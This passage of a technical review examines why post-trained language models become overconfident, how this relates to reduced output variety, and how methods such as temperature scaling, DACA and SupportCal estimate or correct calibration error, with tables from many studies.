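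GRPO can't fix the problem by itself because it only works when some sampled replies are better than others. Almost every sampled decision token already had a probability near 1, so there were no well-calibrated replies to reinforce. Yaldiz and colleagues added a small loss term that pushes the probabilities of the possible decision tokens towards being equal when the answer is wrong. The average ECE fell to 0.09, and accuracy stayed at about 86%.

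*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) also found that, of the reward schemes tested on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a reward for correctness alone produced the most overconfident model. Rewards based on the Brier score, the squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), produced well-calibrated models. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, a confidence of 1 gives an expected Brier score of 0.40, while a confidence of 0.6 gives the lowest possible expected score, 0.24. A reward for correctness alone is the same at either confidence.

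### Rewards for guessing

Evaluations can also encourage overconfident answers. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth sometimes gave partial credit. If a model has a 20% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and admitting ignorance earns nothing, so a developer who optimises for these scores will tend to produce a model that guesses. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues more broadly that training damages calibration because developers generally don't measure it.

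Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model with an 80% chance of being right would lose one point on average by answering, so it should decline to answer.

A model that learns to guess gives an answer where it could have said "I don't know". This shifts probability from admissions of ignorance to answers, which doesn't require sharpening. The shift also looks like head bias if the base model usually guesses, but it is towards the tail if the base model usually admits ignorance.

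### Exceptions

Base models are miscalibrated in some settings. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were underconfident when asked to reason step by step through maths problems. On school maths problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but many of the sampled solutions ended in other answers. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned step by step were also underconfident on school maths, but they were overconfident on harder problems. The researchers also expect base models to be poorly calibrated on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions. A base model that has learned how often people repeat a misconception may be well calibrated to its training text but still give a wrong answer with high confidence.

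Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025), in *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, may have found an overconfident base model. They asked seven models to sort scientific statements into four types, such as causal or correlational. A model labelled "qwen-7b-base" usually had a confidence above 95% but was right only 32.8% of the time, with an ECE of 0.49. Its name suggests a base model, but the researchers describe it as instruction-tuned, so it is unclear which it is.

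The same study contains a clearer comparison between the Pythia base models and Dolly, a family made from them by instruction tuning. All were close to or below the 25% accuracy expected from guessing:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-7B (base) | 25.1% | 0.13 |
| Dolly-7B (tuned) | 24.0% | 0.36 |
| Pythia-12B (base) | 23.1% | 0.15 |
| Dolly-12B (tuned) | 21.2% | 0.56 |

The base models were fairly well calibrated because they spread probability almost evenly over the options, not because they could do the task. Tuning made the models much more confident without making them more accurate. Dolly's developers used supervised fine-tuning on human-written examples, with no reinforcement learning, so supervised training alone can produce severe overconfidence on tasks that its data doesn't cover.

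Some of the off-the-shelf models that Xie and colleagues tested were well calibrated on certain tasks. GLM-4-9B had an ECE of 0.02 to 0.09 on the four classification tasks but 0.32 on the trivia questions, so a single calibration figure for a model can be misleading.

Published results for current closed models often cover how many questions a model answers and how many it gets right. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 when it has no sources to consult. It gives more correct answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower, within the margin of error. More wrong answers don't necessarily mean more overconfidence. If a model answers 100 extra questions with 40% confidence and gets 40 right, it adds 60 errors but is perfectly calibrated on those questions.

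## Do head bias and overconfidence rise and fall together?

Head bias and overconfidence often rise and fall together. Training that concentrates a model's probabilities usually makes the model more confident in its answers, and methods that limit the concentration usually limit the overconfidence too. But several experiments changed one without a matching change in the other, and most of them measured entropy or the variety of replies rather than head bias itself.

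### What a shared cause predicts

If the same sharpening causes both faults, the models and training stages with the most head bias should also be the most overconfident, and undoing either fault should reduce the other. More strictly, the amount of sharpening should match. If post-training raises all of a calibrated base model's probabilities to the power β, the exponent fitted to the post-trained model's tokens will be β, and a temperature of β will make its answers calibrated again. In the earlier example where squaring raised confidence from 60% to 78%, a temperature of 2 brings it back to 60%.

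Theory sets only a weak limit on how far calibration can shift. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) proves that one model's ECE can exceed another's by at most the average of 2√(2 × KL), where KL is the divergence between their answer distributions. At a divergence of 0.125 nats, this limit reaches 1, the highest possible ECE. The squared distribution in the worked example of head bias diverged from its reference by 0.141 nats, so the theorem would not rule out any change in calibration.

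If sharpening causes overconfidence, calibration should get worse at the training stages where models lose variety in their replies. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tracked that variety in two lines of models, Think and Instruct, through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Think lost most of its variety during supervised fine-tuning, and Instruct during DPO. The reported results don't cover calibration, so they can't show whether it got worse at those stages.

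### Confidence and wording in three model pairs

Proskurina and colleagues compared confidence and variety in the base and chat-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using three sets of multiple-choice questions: ARC-Easy (school science), MMLU and CommonsenseQA. To measure confidence, they computed the entropy over the answer options for each question, scaled from 0 to 1. To measure variety, they had each model write five explanations of its answer and measured how much the explanations differed.

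The next table shows how chat tuning changed these measures, ordered by the fall in entropy. ECE here uses the option probabilities and is in percentage points.

| Model and questions | Entropy over options | ECE | Variety between explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ARC-Easy | −0.015 | +0.5 | −0.063 |
| Mistral, ARC-Easy | −0.098 | +1.8 | −0.187 |
| Qwen, ARC-Easy | −0.108 | +4.4 | −0.097 |
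| Llama, CommonsenseQA | −0.146 | +3.8 | −0.041 |
| Llama, MMLU | −0.151 | +5.4 | −0.076 |
| Qwen, CommonsenseQA | −0.192 | +11.1 | −0.080 |
| Qwen, MMLU | −0.299 | +16.9 | −0.043 |
| Mistral, MMLU | −0.352 | +21.1 | −0.177 |
| Mistral, CommonsenseQA | −0.468 | +10.1 | −0.088 |

All three measures moved in the predicted direction in every row. Larger falls in entropy also tended to go with larger rises in ECE, with a rank correlation of 0.88 (1 would mean the same order, 0 no relation). The main exception is the last row, where accuracy rose by 12 points, which justified some of the extra confidence. But entropy and ECE are calculated from the same option probabilities, so a close relation between them is almost guaranteed. The fall in variety between explanations is a more independent measure, and its rank correlation with the rise in ECE is only 0.10.

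The same is true of individual questions. Chat tuning usually lowered both answer entropy and the variety of explanations, but a fall in one barely predicted a fall in the other. On CommonsenseQA, both fell on 69% of questions for Qwen, but variety fell on 73% of the questions where entropy fell and on 72% of those where it rose. For Llama, the last two figures were 68% and 65%.

Proskurina and colleagues then kept only the questions on which both versions chose the same answer, and cut the explanations to equal length. The chat-tuned models' explanations were still more alike. The share of distinct word pairs within them, a second measure of variety, stayed level for Qwen and rose for the other two models. The researchers therefore concluded that confidence and diversity are distinct effects. Their result is evidence against a simple link between confidence and varied wording, but neither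 measure of variety uses a reference model, so the result doesn't settle whether confidence is linked to head bias.

Stated confidence followed yet another pattern. On ARC-Easy, Llama's average stated confidence rose from 49% in the base model to 90% after instruction tuning, while its accuracy stayed at 82%. The base model had been underconfident, so the rise cut the ECE of stated confidence from 33.0 to 8.5 points. The entropy over options barely changed, so sharpening of the answer distribution can't explain such a large rise.

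### A model trained on its own answers

*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) looked for the cause of sharpening in a much simpler kind of training. The researchers had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions at temperature 1 and top-p 0.95, then trained it on its own answers for two passes. After five rounds on the same questions, they tested its confidence on 600 multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

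The starting model was already badly overconfident, with an average confidence of 96% and an accuracy of 57%, so anything that lowered its confidence would appear to improve it. The researchers therefore calibrated the starting model with a fitted temperature, kept that temperature fixed, and measured how far average confidence later drifted from accuracy, with positive drift meaning overconfidence.

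Accuracy and the overall ranking of right answers above wrong ones hardly changed over the five rounds. But the average entropy of the model's own answers fell from 0.293 to 0.117 nats over the first four rounds, and confidence ended 4.9 points too high. Accuracy on the most confident fifth of answers also fell, from 87% to 80%.

Training a model on its own samples doesn't have to sharpen it. If p(y) is the probability of answer y and ∇ denotes the change per small step in the parameters, the expected update is:

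sum over y of p(y) × ∇log p(y) = sum over y of ∇p(y) = ∇(1) = 0

If training raises each answer's probability as often as the model gives that answer, the changes cancel out on average because the probabilities always add up to 1, as in the earlier example of rewarding every sample equally.

The standard procedure breaks this balance in two ways. Top-p sampling at 0.95 makes the model take its top token whenever that token has a probability of at least 95%. This happened at 73% of steps in the starting model and at 90% after five rounds, so truncation had more effect as the model got sharper. The second pass also fits the same sampled answer again, which pulls the model towards that one answer rather than towards its whole distribution.

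Sumit and colleagues removed each cause separately and then both together. The table shows these runs and some others. The second column gives the average share of entropy the model kept from one round to the next.

| Training | Entropy kept per round | Calibration drift |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: two passes, top-p 0.95 | 79.5% | +0.049 |
| Only the more confident half of the answers | 83.0% | +0.046 |
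| No truncation, two passes | 85.6% | +0.026 |
| Four answers per question, top-p 0.95 | 85.6% | −0.094 |
| One pass, top-p 0.95 | 94.4% | −0.017 |
| Focal loss (less weight on confident tokens) | 96.9% | −0.132 |
| One pass, no truncation | 100.3% | −0.073 |
| Half the answers replaced by reference answers | 131.3% | −0.190 |

Most of the sharpening came from training on the same answers more than once. A control run that trained twice on half of the answers, for as many steps as a single pass over all of them, kept only 88.1% of the entropy per round, so the benefit of a single pass doesn't come just from training less. With one pass and no truncation, entropy stayed flat, as predicted, at 0.292 nats in the first round and 0.296 four rounds later.

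That run still drifted by −0.073, so the model became underconfident even though its entropy on its own answers hadn't changed. Two other runs each kept 85.6% of their entropy, but one ended overconfident and the other underconfident. The researchers suggest that fitting tokens the model already predicts confidently raises its confidence, while giving more weight to uncertain tokens lowers it. These effects may not balance on multiple-choice questions even when entropy stays flat.

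Even so, across all 19 training procedures in the study, those that kept more entropy tended to end up less confident, with a rank correlation of about −0.87. Differences in entropy between procedures therefore predict the direction in which their calibration differs, but a procedure that leaves entropy unchanged can still change calibration. Eleven of the procedures, including the one with flat entropy, had only one run each. The study also measured entropy and confidence on different tasks, using short trivia answers for entropy and multiple-choice letters for confidence.

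### Limiting entropy loss in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning allows a more direct intervention, because researchers can limit how much it narrows a model and keep the rest of the training the same. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-RFT*, trained Qwen2.5 base models on maths problems with no KL penalty, with the usual penalty and with a modified one. For a token with probability π under the new model and p under the base model, the two penalties average these quantities:

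usual: log(π / p)

modified: log(π / (0.8 × π + 0.2 × p))

If training raises a token's probability from 0.1% to 90%, the usual penalty term is 6.8 and the modified one is 0.22, its maximum. The model can therefore adopt a useful token that its base model almost never chose. Neither penalty has a maximum when training lowers a token's probability, so both strongly discourage making the base model's likely tokens rare.

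These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. Confidence is the agreement among ten samples, and the ECE is for TruthfulQA.

| Training | Maths problems solved in four attempts | TruthfulQA accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.0% | 48.9% | 0.102 |
| No penalty | 61.0% | 35.0% | 0.210 |
| Usual penalty | 51.0% | 48.0% | 0.125 |
| Modified penalty | 60.0% | 46.5% | 0.132 |

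Token entropy fell almost to zero without a penalty, stayed much higher with the usual penalty, and ended in between with the modified one. Expected calibration error (ECE) was highest without a penalty, lowest with the usual one, and in between with the modified one, as we would expect if head bias and overconfidence share a cause. Results were similar with two other training algorithms and with a 7-billion-parameter model.

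However, the model trained without a penalty also lost 13.9 points of accuracy on TruthfulQA. Its ECE rose by 10.8 points, and the lost accuracy could account for that whole rise even if confidence had stayed the same. In the larger model, accuracy fell by 15.2 points and ECE rose by only 5.6.

A further experiment trained on successful and failed attempts separately. Reinforcing only the successful attempts made the model overconfident, with an ECE of 0.19. Only making failed attempts less likely gave a higher ECE of 0.242, because the model gave correct answers with low confidence. A high ECE after reinforcement learning can therefore come from underconfidence rather than sharpening.

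In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and added a term that directly rewarded or penalised entropy. Before training, correct replies had a higher average log-probability per token than incorrect ones. GRPO raised both and narrowed the gap. Penalising entropy strengthened this effect and rewarding it weakened it, so four settings of the term ranked the same way on how much entropy fell and on how overconfident the model became.

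This is good evidence that head bias and overconfidence move together under GRPO, but the narrower gap between correct and incorrect replies is only weak evidence of lost information. Suppose the tokens of correct replies have a probability of 90% and those of incorrect replies 80%, with one alternative token at each step. The log-probabilities differ by 0.118. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 98.8% and 94.1%, which shrinks the difference to 0.048. Correct replies still rank above incorrect ones, and a temperature of 2 would restore the original gap.

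### A cause specific to GRPO

Overconfidence can also come from a detail of the training algorithm. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to state the probability that switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. On average, this reward is highest for honest probabilities.

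After comparing each reward with the group's average, GRPO divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The division causes the trouble. Suppose the true chance is 70% and a group contains three replies, stating 60%, 70% and 80%:

| Stated probability | Average advantage without division | Average advantage with division |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.005 | −0.53 |
| 70% | +0.017 | +0.08 |
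| 80% | −0.012 | +0.45 |

The three rewards are further apart when the event doesn't happen than when it does. Dividing by their larger standard deviation then shrinks the penalty for saying 80%, so training favours the overconfident reply. The distortion grows as the predictions become more extreme.

In the gene experiment, standard GRPO gave an ECE of 0.292, compared with 0.036 without the division. Two other reinforcement learning algorithms gave ECEs similar to the lower figure, and accuracy stayed at 67% to 68% throughout. *AlphaBet* (2026), a study of forecasting models, adds that the division can also flatten probabilities or shift them between outcomes, depending on the spread of the rewards.

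This kind of overconfidence depends little on how concentrated the output is. A model that always writes "70%" for events with a 70% chance is perfectly calibrated, even though its output has almost no entropy.

### Training for variety

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, came closer to changing both faults with one setting. The usual KL penalty rewards entropy and also discourages replies that the reference model finds unlikely. They gave these two effects separate strengths:

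objective = average reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy with the reference model

When α = β, this is the ordinary RLHF objective. When α is larger than β, the best distribution is the ordinary optimum with every reply's probability raised to the power β/α. The ratio α/β therefore acts as a temperature on whole replies, and the researchers call it the global temperature.

Suppose that 80% of raters prefer reply A to reply B and the reference model gives both equal probability. With both strengths at 0.1, the optimum gives A odds of 4^10, or about a million to one. Raising α to 0.2 reduces the odds to about a thousand to one, and raising it to 1 reduces them to 4 to 1, which matches the raters.

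In the calibration experiment, ordinary DPO made a Mistral-7B model less well calibrated on MMLU and TruthfulQA than it was after supervised fine-tuning. Raising the global temperature during training brought ECE below its level after supervised fine-tuning, with accuracy similar to DPO's. The same method also made chat replies more varied and reduced their quality less than raising the token temperature did. One would expect this pattern from a shared cause, but the researchers measured the variety of chat replies in a different Mistral model with different training data. They also didn't compare the chosen tokens with a reference, so the study is better evidence of a link between diversity and calibration than of one between head bias and calibration.

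Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, trained models to sample better and could have tested whether the models' confidence also improved. They fine-tuned 12 open-weight models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters on prompts asking for a random number from a stated distribution. One method trained the models on the exact probability of every possible next token, and the other on numbers sampled from the stated distribution. On 12 kinds of distribution not used in training, the typical error fell to between a half and a quarter of its original size.

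The effect extended to ordinary-language requests such as "name a random city". With the first method, the number of first tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability rose from 3.5 to 536 in Qwen3-14B. Eight of the 12 models gave significantly more distinct answers. The clearest drawback was lower accuracy in school maths.

"Calibration" in the title means matching a requested distribution. None of the six test groups compared confidence with correctness. The researchers ran short versions of MMLU and TruthfulQA, but only to check whether the models had lost ability. Computing ECE on those questions before and after fine-tuning would show whether a model that samples more faithfully also becomes less overconfident.

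### The temperature test

If sharpening is uniform, one temperature should restore both the token statistics and the confidence in answers, on every task.

Kadavath and colleagues found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that RLHF models were badly calibrated, but that a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on several tasks. They warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature could fix. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) reported that GPT-4's stated confidence was much better calibrated than its answer probabilities, even after temperature scaling.

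Later work has mostly needed more than one temperature. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) predicted a separate temperature for each token because RLHF had shifted calibration by varying amounts. This improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) argues that a temperature fitted to one dataset transfers poorly to others, and that a model may have no single temperature that works everywhere. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) fitted separate temperatures for different types of question. These helped the overconfident Gemma 4 models considerably, but they didn't always carry over from the calibration questions to the test.

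Sampling from a target distribution gives a similar result. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), a Llama model's answers to questions from the game show *Family Feud* had an average distance of 0.22 from the target distributions. The best single temperature reduced this to 0.17, and the best temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11, so about half of the possible improvement required setting the temperature separately for each question. Baldelli and colleagues also tried rescaling their original chat models. Even with the best temperature for each prompt, chosen after seeing the results, the rescaled model beat both fine-tuned versions only for the smallest of the 12 models.

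None of these studies tested both tokens and answers, but the self-training study allows a rough comparison. Calibrating Qwen3-1.7B's multiple-choice answers took an average temperature of 10.5. Text sampled near that temperature would be gibberish, since text-davinci-002 already wrote nonsense at 1.9, so the token distribution in ordinary text can't have been sharpened nearly as much.

Matching the base model's entropy doesn't restore a trained model's other properties. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) raised the temperature of models trained with verifiable rewards until their entropy equalled that of the base model at 0.6. The trained models still solved fewer problems than the base model when both had many attempts. In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026), the largest group of similar replies typically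 contained 97% of a 3-billion-parameter chat model's replies, compared with 38% for its base. Raising the temperature restored variety but made the replies so much worse that choosing among them by vote couldn't match a single ordinary reply.

Temperature also can't change which option ranks first. Ansari found no sign in the base model of which number its chat-tuned version would favour, so no temperature could recover the base distribution in those cases. The same limit applies to tone. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that models still preferred confident phrases to cautious ones at the maximum temperature setting.

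Finding a temperature that corrects overconfidence would also be weak evidence about its cause. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) points out that a high enough temperature makes any model underconfident. Some temperature between that one and the model's original setting will therefore match average confidence to accuracy, whatever caused the overconfidence.

### Does the concentration fall on wording or on answers?

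One rival explanation is that post-training mainly standardizes the wording and format of replies, which would produce head bias without affecting confidence in facts. Some evidence supports this. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) examined the early phase of reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, when performance rises fastest, and found that entropy fell most at tokens unrelated to the task.

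*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that training can even widen the distribution where the model was already uncertain. It trained the base version of Qwen3-14B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. More than 86% of the highest-entropy tokens were the same in the trained and base models, and entropy rose most at tokens where it was already high, whereas uniform sharpening would have lowered it. DAPO may be a special case, though, because it lets unlikely tokens gain more probability in each update than GRPO does, and Jin and colleagues found that this change alone can make entropy rise during training.

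*The Invisible Leash* (2025) measures variety in wording separately from variety in answers. It samples 32 solutions per question, averages the entropy at each token, and computes the entropy of the final answers. A model that words the same solution 32 different ways has high token entropy but zero answer entropy.

Answer entropy does fall after reinforcement learning, so wording can't be the whole explanation. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) sampled 256 solutions per question from two small Qwen2.5 models before and after training and grouped them by final answer. After training, the answers were more concentrated at every difficulty level, including on questions the base model almost never solved. On harder questions, they often concentrated on a wrong answer.

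### Can the concentration be warranted?

Models may also sample likely text more often because it is better. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du tested this without any training. They sharpened a base model's distribution by raising the probability of each whole solution to a power greater than one, then sampled from the result. Computing this distribution exactly would require summing over every possible solution, so they used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which repeatedly proposes a changed solution and accepts or rejects it, mostly according to how much likelier it is than the current one. Over many steps, the resulting solutions approach samples from the sharpened distribution.

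Power sampling nearly matched GRPO on single attempts and sometimes beat it. With several attempts per problem, it did better than both GRPO and the base model. Sharpening can therefore improve answers, but power sampling avoided GRPO's loss of variety, so GRPO must do more than sharpen whole solutions.

This method also increases head bias, by design, without increasing overconfidence in answer probabilities. It doesn't change the model's parameters, so if the base model's probabilities for the options of a multiple-choice question were calibrated, they stay calibrated. Only confidence measured by agreement between samples would rise, because the sampler returns the favoured answer more often.

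Confidence can rise without a matching gain in accuracy. In the earlier example of sharpening three answers, confidence kept rising after accuracy had nearly reached its ceiling. The mismatch is clearer on questions that the base model almost never solved, where greater agreement on a wrong answer brings no gain in accuracy. Jin and colleagues also found that accuracy could improve without a fall in entropy. When they kept entropy near its starting value, accuracy on a maths competition still rose and ended higher than with ordinary GRPO.

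### Variety among valid answers and doubt about one fact

A flat distribution can mean that many answers are acceptable or that the model can't reliably identify the right one. Suppose a model splits its answers 60%, 30% and 10% both when asked to name a primary colour and when asked for the year of a battle. Sharpening the colour distribution reduces variety but causes no errors, since all three colours are right, whereas sharpening the year distribution can make the model overconfident, since only one year can be right. The two distributions have the same entropy and would have the same measured head bias.

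A loss of variety on open-ended prompts is therefore weak evidence of overconfidence about facts. Raising the temperature restores variety when the model is asked to pick a colour, but it also makes the model give the wrong year more often when asked when something happened.

In reasoning tasks, low confidence mostly indicates likely error. Li, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Smart, Not Hard*, had small models sample freely only at steps where the top token's probability fell within a chosen range, and take the top token everywhere else. Sampling at the least confident steps added few new final answers and didn't improve the majority vote. The largest gains came from steps where the top token had a probability of 30% to 60%.

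They then tried the reverse, increasing head bias by taking the top token whenever its probability was below 30% and sampling normally otherwise. With 32 solutions per problem, this raised the majority-vote accuracy of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on school maths from 38.6% to 40.6%. Another rule, which also increases head bias by removing tokens with a low estimated chance of being correct, reached 47.1%.

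The correctness estimates count a token as right only if it matches the next token in a reference solution. A good alternative wording counts as an error, so some of the apparent doubt at uncertain steps reflects the fact that several wordings are valid. The majority-vote results don't have this problem, because they depend only on the final answers.

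## Can overconfidence be estimated without labelled answers?

A model's probabilities don't show how often its answers are right, so estimating overconfidence without labels requires an assumption. Label-free methods usually assume that the base model is calibrated on the task. They can remove most of a chat-tuned model's calibration error on multiple-choice questions when this is true, but can miss severe overconfidence almost entirely when it isn't.

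### Two explanations for the same probabilities

Suppose a base model assigns 60% probability to its answer on each of 1,000 questions, and the chat-tuned version assigns 90% to the same answers. If post-training added knowledge, 900 of the answers may be right, which would make the chat-tuned model calibrated and the base model underconfident. If post-training only sharpened the probabilities, 600 may be right, and the chat-tuned model would be overconfident by 30 points. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so head-bias statistics computed from them can't distinguish the two.

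Overconfidence splits into two parts:

chat confidence − accuracy = (chat confidence − base confidence) + (base confidence − accuracy)

Unlabelled questions are enough to measure the difference between the two models, which is 30 points here, but not the base model's own error. That error is zero if 600 answers are right and −30 points if 900 are.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proved a general version of this limit for classifiers that move from labelled data to new, unlabelled data. Even with perfect knowledge of the labelled distribution and the new inputs, one can identify an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if one's assumptions about the change determine how likely each label is for each new input. No single method can therefore estimate accuracy under every kind of change.

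Contradictory answers can reveal overconfidence even without labels. In the earlier example, the model reached A in six of ten replies and B in four, so at most 60% of the replies can be right, and its decision-token confidence of 99% is at least 39 points too high. If a model answers each question twice and the two answers disagree on a share d of the questions, its accuracy can't exceed 1 − d/2. But consistent answers don't rule out overconfidence, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

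Two models' predictions can also contradict each other. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one model puts the chance of an investment doubling at 10% in half of the cases and 70% in the other half, while a second model always puts it at 50%. The first model's predictions average 40%, so the two models can't both be calibrated. If the second is calibrated, raising the first model's predictions to 20% and 80% lowers its mean squared error by 0.01, regardless of how the successes are divided between the two halves.

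Kong and colleagues proved that, if the reference model is calibrated, an improvement can be guaranteed exactly when the two models can't both be calibrated. In the opening example, the two can't both be calibrated, but the probabilities don't show which one is wrong. If the chat-tuned model had assigned those answers 90% probability on half of the questions and 30% on the rest, both models could have been calibrated.

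### Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, built a method on the assumption of a calibrated base model. Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA) has five steps:

1. Collect multiple-choice questions from the task, without their answers.
2. Run both models on each question and record the probability of every option.
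3. Keep only the questions on which both models have the same top option.
4. On these questions, find the temperature τ that brings the chat-tuned model's probabilities closest to the base model's.
5. Apply that temperature to all of the chat-tuned model's answers.

"Closest" means that τ minimises the average KL divergence:

sum over options i of p_i × log( p_i / q_i(τ) )

Here p_i is the base model's probability for option i, and q_i(τ) is the chat-tuned model's probability after dividing its scores by the temperature τ. With two options, a temperature of 5.4 lowers a probability of 90% to 60%.

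### Why disagreements push confidence too low

Suppose the method kept every question and matched the chat-tuned model's average confidence to that of a calibrated base model. The result would equal the base model's accuracy, which is usually lower than the chat-tuned model's. The two models are equally accurate where they agree, so the shortfall comes entirely from the disagreements:

shortfall = share of disagreements × (chat accuracy on them − base accuracy on them)

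The KL fit can lower confidence even further because it compares the models option by option. When they choose different options, it compares the chat-tuned model's confidence in its choice with the probability the base model gives that same option.

An invented set of 100 four-option questions illustrates the size of the effect. The chat-tuned model always assigns 95% to its answer and splits the rest evenly. On 80 questions, the base model favours the same answer and assigns it 80%. On the other 20, it favours a different answer, assigning it 40% and each other option 20%. The base model's answers are right 80% of the time in the first group and 40% in the second, so it is calibrated. The chat-tuned model is right on 55% of the 20 disagreements, which makes its overall accuracy 75%.

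Because the chat-tuned model's probabilities are the same on every question, the best temperature brings its confidence to the average probability that the base model gives to the chat-tuned model's answers:

| Questions used in the fit | Temperature | Confidence after the fit | Accuracy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 agreements | 1.63 | 80% | 75% | +5 points |
| 80 agreements and 7 disagreements | 1.83 | 75% | 75% | 0 |
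| All 100 | 2.18 | 68% | 75% | −7 points |

Using every question makes the model underconfident, but using only the agreements leaves it somewhat overconfident.

Luo, Wang and colleagues also state that if the base model gives the chat-tuned model's answer a probability below 1/k, where k is the number of options, a single such disagreement drives the best temperature to infinity. This is true for two options. The chat-tuned model's answer stays above 50% at any finite temperature, so if the base model gives it 30%, the closest fit is at infinite temperature, where both options have 50%.

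With more options, the statement can fail. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SupportCal*, derived the exact condition from the slope of the divergence with respect to 1/τ, which at infinite temperature is:

slope = plain average of the chat-tuned model's scores − average weighted by the base model's probabilities

The best temperature is finite only if this slope is negative. Suppose the chat-tuned model's scores for four answers are 3, 2.9, 0 and 0, and the base model's probabilities are 20%, 70%, 5% and 5%. The slope is 1.475 − 2.63, or about −1.16, so the best temperature is finite even though the base model gives the chat-tuned model's top answer a probability below 25%. The base model's top answer has the chat-tuned model's second-highest score, only 0.1 below the highest, so the two distributions are closer than their top answers suggest.

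### Results for DACA

Luo, Wang and colleagues tested DACA on MMLU, MedMCQA (questions from medical entrance exams) and MathQA (maths word problems). The models included open-weight families such as Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Yi-1.5. Some of the ECE results are below, with a temperature fitted on labelled answers for comparison where available:

| Chat-tuned model | Questions | Reference | Before | DACA | Labelled temperature |
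|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MMLU | Own base | 16.4% | 8.4% | 8.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | MMLU | Own base | 23.7% | 8.6% | 9.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | MMLU | Own base | 12.9% | 7.8% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MedMCQA | Own base | 21.8% | 3.9% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | MedMCQA | Gemma-3-12B base | 21.23% | 6.99% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | MedMCQA | Gemma-3-12B base | 20.47% | 6.72% | – |

DACA did about as well as the labelled method. The comparison somewhat favours DACA on MMLU, because the researchers fitted a separate temperature for each of the 57 subjects and had few labelled questions per subject.

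The GPT-4o test also used base models from two other families as references. The Gemma reference had the lowest ECE of its own (4.42%) and gave the best result. GPT-4o's ECE fell to 7.82% with Qwen2.5-7B as the reference (own ECE 6.99%) and to 7.98% with Llama-3-8B (own ECE 9.45%). A smaller model from another company can therefore serve as the reference for a closed model, at least on these questions. But we can't infer anything from this result about GPT-4o's own base model, or about whether sharpening caused GPT-4o's overconfidence.

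DACA also worked at each stage of one post-training recipe for Llama-3.1-8B. On MedMCQA, ECE was 14.9% after supervised fine-tuning, 25.1% after DPO and 25.2% after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. DACA reduced these to between 4.6% and 6.0%.

For open-ended questions, DACA prompts each model for a "yes" or "no" on whether the answer is correct, then aligns the probabilities of those two words. On TruthfulQA, this cut ECE from 31.0% to 5.2% for Qwen2.5-32B, but only from 47.2% to 25.4% for Qwen2.5-14B. Even the 5.2% result is less useful than it looks, because all six models in this test had a mean squared error between 0.252 and 0.331 after DACA, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering "50%" every time.

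### SupportCal

Discarding every question on which the chat-tuned model and its base disagree can waste a lot of data. Luo, Lin and colleagues found that the two disagreed on a median of 28.9% of questions in MedMCQA and 46.7% in MathQA. As they added these questions back into the fit, ECE fell until roughly 40% to 60% of them were included, then rose. The invented example follows the same pattern.

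Their method, SupportCal, keeps all the disagreements but gives them less weight. Agreements have a weight of 1, and each disagreement has:

weight = support × corroboration

Support is the base model's probability for the chat-tuned model's answer, divided by the base model's probability for its own most probable answer. Corroboration is the same ratio averaged over one or more other base models of similar size. SupportCal then fits a single temperature to the base model's probabilities, as DACA does.

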